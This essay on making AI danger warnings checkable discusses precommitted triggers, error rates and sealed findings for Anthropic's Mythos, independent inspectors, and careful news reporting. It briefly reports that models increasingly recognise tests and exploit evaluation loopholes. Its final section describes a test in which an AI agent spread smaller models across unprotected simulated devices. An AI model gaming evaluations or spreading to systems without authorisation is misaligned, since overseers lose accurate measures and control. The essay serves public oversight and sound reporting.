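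| Part | Executive Order 14409 | The Fable suspension | An invented commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A secret level of hacking ability | None published beforehand | The model takes over a defended practice network in at least 3 of 10 attempts |
| Test | A classified benchmark | A report that researchers had bypassed safeguards | The same simulation, with the method public and the details secret |
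| Responsible body | The NSA director | The Commerce Department | One body runs the test and another decides |
| Action | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Export controls that took both models offline | Only vetted users get the hacking functions |
| Expiry date | None | None published; lifted after 18 days | 90 days, unless the deciding body publishes reasons to renew |

The main advantage of setting a threshold in advance is that people choose it while they are calm and don't yet know whose model will reach it. They are then less likely to overreact to a frightening headline or excuse a favoured company. Critics also know beforehand which result would end a restriction, and can hold the government to it.

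A commitment should also cover inconclusive tests, which are the usual reason for a precautionary classification. One sensible default is a short restriction while someone runs a better test. Without a default, the developer and the government will have the argument the commitment was meant to settle.

Testing is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous model might stay below the trigger. A commitment can also cover the wrong danger. One aimed only at criminals, for example, would not have covered the summer's intrusions by AI agents. Officials therefore need some power to act outside the agreed triggers, with a short time limit and a duty to publish their reasons.

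Expiry dates can cause a useful protection to lapse because nobody had time to renew it. That risk is usually worth taking for a measure adopted on weak evidence, because a renewal date forces someone to review what has been learned since the alarm. A permanent rule can continue for years without anyone checking whether the danger was real.

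## Announcing and reporting a danger in proportion to the evidence

Governments would have to guess less if a developer's first warning included evidence that outsiders could check. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave far more detail than OpenAI later gave in its first warning about Astra. Readers still had to wait 45 days to learn what share of the checked findings were real.

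### What makes a warning checkable

| What a developer can include | What it costs the developer | What Anthropic provided on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison with existing tools, on the same task and budget | It may show that something cheaper does as well | Scores for its own older models |
| Error rates, with the number of findings checked | Reviewers' fees, and publicity for its failures | Agreement on severity in 198 reports, but no overall rate of false findings |
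| An outside test published the same day | Early access for the tester, and no control over the result | Comments from partners; the AI Security Institute (AISI) published later in April |
| Sealed findings with an opening date | It cannot quietly drop the ones that fail | Hashes, with details to follow once fixes were in place |
| A dated forecast of harm | Everyone can see if it was wrong | A warning that "it will not be long" before the ability spreads |
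| Conditions for a later release | It cannot release the model whenever it needs the money | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, with no pass mark |

An expense or risk makes a company's warning more credible only if it is greater for a company that is exaggerating. A polished video costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one, so it isn't evidence of the danger. An error rate is much more informative. In May, Anthropic reported that 1,587 of the 1,752 flaws its reviewers had checked were real. Publishing that cost the company little beyond the reviewers' fees, but if only 300 had been real, publishing the result would have humiliated it.

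Anthropic's May post also had numbers that are much less useful to a reader than 1,587 out of 1,752. Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws, but didn't say how many of them anyone had checked. It added that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers, but it gave neither rate.

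Sealing findings works best if the developer seals its judgments along with the facts. Anthropic includes the model's severity rating in the file behind each hash, and the outside firm's rating if there is one. If the firm later changes its rating, the published page shows both the old and the new. This makes an inflated rating hard to hide. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had acknowledged by June that Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did.

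Anthropic could easily have been more specific about the future. It did not publish its forecast that similar models would be widely available within a year until 22 May, though banks and governments could have used it in April. It also did not say what its safeguards had to achieve before a general release. If it had named a test and a passing score beforehand, people could have argued about the result instead of the company's motives.

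Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biology in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's November system card. The new model's results were moderately better than the old one's, and Anthropic decided they did not cross its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have crossed it.

Admitting weaknesses is not enough to make a warning trustworthy. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s in which acknowledging an argument's weaknesses made it more persuasive, especially to sceptical audiences. A clever marketer would therefore admit some weakness too. An admission is more trustworthy if it includes a number that somebody else can check.

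When a critic questioned Anthropic's record in October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited as evidence acts that had cost the company something, including the delay of Mythos. He also granted that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that the acts were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. Reporting an error rate costs far less than delaying a product, but it is harder to explain away as the result of other motives.

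### When full evidence would help attackers

Publishing all the evidence for a danger could help criminals, which is why Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws secret in April. But a company can publish error rates, comparisons with other tools and dated forecasts without helping attackers break into anything.

For the rest, a trusted third party can look at the secret material and tell the public what it found. Without describing a single flaw, it could report:

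- how many findings it drew at random and how many of them were real
- whether the exploits worked on current software with its defences on, and in how many attempts
- how much help people gave the model
- how many of the same flaws an older model or an ordinary tool found on the same budget
- what it asked to see and the developer refused to show

The sample could be small. If an inspector drew 100 candidates at random and 80 proved real, the true share would probably be between about 72% and 88%. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings for Anthropic by November, so another hundred would have been a small addition. Because those firms concentrated on the most severe findings, a small random sample could reveal more about the remaining candidates than thousands of the existing reviews do.

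AISI's report on Mythos shows that a useful public statement can be brief. AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and added that AI's hacking performance was already improving rapidly. Alarmed readers needed to know about that existing trend, and dismissive readers needed to know that the model was still an improvement.

An inspector can also disagree with the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access inside Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz uses this estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. The estimate was for a different internal model, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it gives critics a figure that Anthropic did not choose. In October, METR had questioned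 the method of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, which a developer's own staff would find much harder to do in public.

An independent inspector has to choose its own sample, publish without the developer's approval and get its funding from someone other than the developer. The six firms that check Anthropic's findings don't qualify, because Anthropic engaged them. Anthropic seems open to the idea in principle, since it wrote in its April announcement that an independent body might be the "ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

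Even a fully independent inspector could not confirm the forecast of harm. Some people would also suspect the inspector of being too close to the industry, particularly if it relied on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

### The dispute over how Anthropic presented Mythos

Some critics of the launch share Anthropic's fears about AI. They argued that the public has limited patience for such warnings, and that each one that looks self-serving reduces it, while a poorly supported one reduces it more. Companies rarely turn away revenue for ethical reasons, so someone who knew nothing else about Anthropic could reasonably assume that it had a commercial motive. The Project Glasswing website, which looked like a product launch, would have confirmed that suspicion.

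These critics also thought the evidence was thin for such a large claim. Cybersecurity took up about six pages of the system card, and the experiments there compared Mythos only with other Anthropic models. They would have preferred Anthropic to arrange access for its partners privately and let AISI announce the results.

The technology writer Om Malik objected to the presentation for a different reason. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), he notes that a mythos, in the old Greek sense, is a story people receive rather than verify, and he takes the name as an instruction to treat the model that way. He reads too much into the name. Anthropic's footnote explains it as the Greek for "utterance" or "narrative", and a company that wanted nobody to verify its story would be unlikely to have published hashes. Malik's broader complaint, that the company asked for belief on its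 own authority, was fair about most of the evidence in April.

Anthropic's defenders replied that a quiet warning would have persuaded nobody, and that people who want to dismiss a danger will find a reason whoever announces it. They said the important audience was governments and security specialists, whom Anthropic could brief directly without first convincing the public. They also thought it would be perverse to make companies keep safety problems secret until they had overwhelming proof. If Anthropic had said nothing, they argued, rumours would have spread, and critics might then have accused it of using leaks as marketing.

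The point about rumours is the strongest, because Anthropic's draft had already leaked on 26 March. Saying nothing in April would have left the leaked version as the main public account. This answers the proposal to keep quiet, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have included a rival's model in its comparisons or waited for AISI, which would have taken about three weeks at most. The glossy website was also unnecessary if specialists were the audience that mattered.

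It is harder to say whether the launch used up goodwill. Many commentators called it a stunt, but they might have said the same about a plainer announcement. Research on false alarms is mixed, and nobody measured how the public would have reacted to the same claims from AISI.

### Steps for reporters

Schneier complained in June that so many outlets had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic's claims about Mythos that people took them for common wisdom. Few reporters can test a model themselves, but most of what follows adds only a sentence or two to a story.

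A report should first name whoever made the claim and say what they gain if readers believe it. A phrase like "Anthropic, which sells access to the model, says" is usually enough. The same applies to claims made by critics.

A reporter should also say what nobody outside the company has checked. Olson did this when she wrote that it was hard to judge the warnings about Mythos "with no insight into the model itself". She was less careful about GPT-2. She wrote that OpenAI eventually released it and "nothing happened" beyond greater intrigue, but nobody could have known that from the evidence.

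Small changes in wording can also make a danger sound more certain. Health researchers have tested how readers rank the verbs in headlines. According to the summary in Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, readers don't consistently treat "may", "might" or "could" as stronger than one another, but they rank "can cause" above all three. A reporter therefore need not worry about choosing between "may" and "could", but changing "could" to "can" strengthens the claim. Leaving out a condition can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic wrote that Mythos could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser *when a user directed it to*. Without those words, a reader may picture a model that attacks computers by itself.

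Reporters should quote at least one person who has seen the evidence. Much of the April coverage relied on people who had only read the announcement. Mozilla's engineers had used Mythos on their own code, and their assessment was more useful than alarm or dismissal. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw. Reporters should also ask whether these sources need the developer's permission to speak, as Glasswing partners did until May.

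Finally, a reporter should plan to revisit the story 90 and 180 days after the announcement. The first date matches the usual disclosure deadline for software flaws, and the second allows for flaws reported in the meantime. For Mythos, the dates were 6 July and 4 October. The first error rates and AISI's tests were public by July, and the maintainers' lower severity ratings were public by October. Anthropic later corrected some of its October totals, so a reporter should also give the date of every figure.

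### Whether accuracy costs coverage

Reporters often take their wording from press releases, so careful wording may have to start there. Press officers might fear that nobody will cover a cautious release. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that tested this with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders.

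The offices sent in 312 press releases about health research shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, for example that wine "may" raise the risk of cancer if the study had only observed wine drinkers. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both changes, and the control group got only a harmless synonym. The offices could reject any suggestion. Two researchers who did not know each release's group then coded the 2,257 resulting news items.

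| Result | By assigned group: with and without the change | By what the release finally said: with and without |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claims in the news that matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News items that said whether the study could show cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |
| Releases that got any coverage, by matched wording | 55% and 55% | Between 58% and 60% for both |
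| Releases that got any coverage, by added statement | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

The large differences in the last column don't come from random assignment. Press officers who write carefully may also deal with more careful journalists. In the randomised comparison, only the small improvement in headlines was statistically significant, and it came entirely from the group that got both changes. In that group, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49 to 52% in the others.

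The randomised comparison was weak because many offices were already writing carefully. Of the final headlines about observational studies, 76% were suitably cautious when offices received suggestions, compared with 70% when they did not. The offices also rejected more than half of the suggested headlines. The trial therefore gives some evidence that better releases lead to better news, but it cannot show how large the effect is.

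Accuracy did not seem to reduce coverage, though the two figures of 55% are uncertain enough to allow for a moderate loss, perhaps to about 46%, or a similar gain. Observational studies are consistent with this. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, 63% of releases with a caveat about cause got coverage, compared with 47% of those without one, and the 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues found no evidence that exaggeration attracted more news.

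Press officers can evidently change their habits. Bratton and colleagues found that the share of press releases making unsupported causal claims fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% a year later, after Sumner's study had drawn wide attention. They caution that 2014 may simply have been a bad year, since the rate in 2011 was 19%.

Accuracy may reduce AI developers' publicity more than the trial suggests. The trial counted whether a release got any coverage, not whether it made the front page, which may matter more to a company about to sell shares. Its releases also described peer-reviewed research, whereas a developer usually announces its own unreviewed tests. Still, a company as famous as Anthropic hardly needs to exaggerate to get reporters to write about a dangerous model.

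### Rewriting a headline

In October 2026, the conservative American news site Townhall published *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026). The headline continued "There's Just One Problem", and the article was sceptical, but anyone who read only the first part of the headline saw the alarming claim without the doubt.

According to Townhall, Anthropic ran two separate experiments. In one, it bought 15 cheap Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a single model across them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a short paragraph of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes. In the other, it built a private network of eight simulated Android devices and deliberately left a debugging port open without a password. An AI agent found the other devices, copied files to them and started a smaller model on each one it reached.

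A headline in proportion to that evidence might be:

**AI agent spreads smaller models across unprotected simulated devices in Anthropic test**

- "May soon" is gone because the experiment shows what happened in a test, not when it will happen elsewhere. Townhall reports that Anthropic thought some of its smaller models might be only months from replicating on everyday devices. That forecast belongs in the article, with its date and the company's reasons.
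- "Replicate" becomes "spreads smaller models". The agent did not copy itself. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's rival Meta, pointed out that the capable model ran on separate servers throughout.
- "Household devices" becomes "simulated devices", because the agent never spread to a real one. The TV boxes were real, but they belonged to the other experiment, and combining the two makes the danger look closer than either does alone.
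- "Unprotected" is new. The article should add how many real devices have the same port open, since the practical danger depends heavily on that number.
- "Anthropic says" becomes "in Anthropic test", which still tells readers that the company ran the experiment itself.

The new headline may prove too mild if Anthropic's forecast is right, but a reporter can correct it when somebody shows an agent copying itself between real devices. Townhall went too far in the other direction when it concluded that today's AI systems are "mediocre" at best, since neither experiment was designed to test that.
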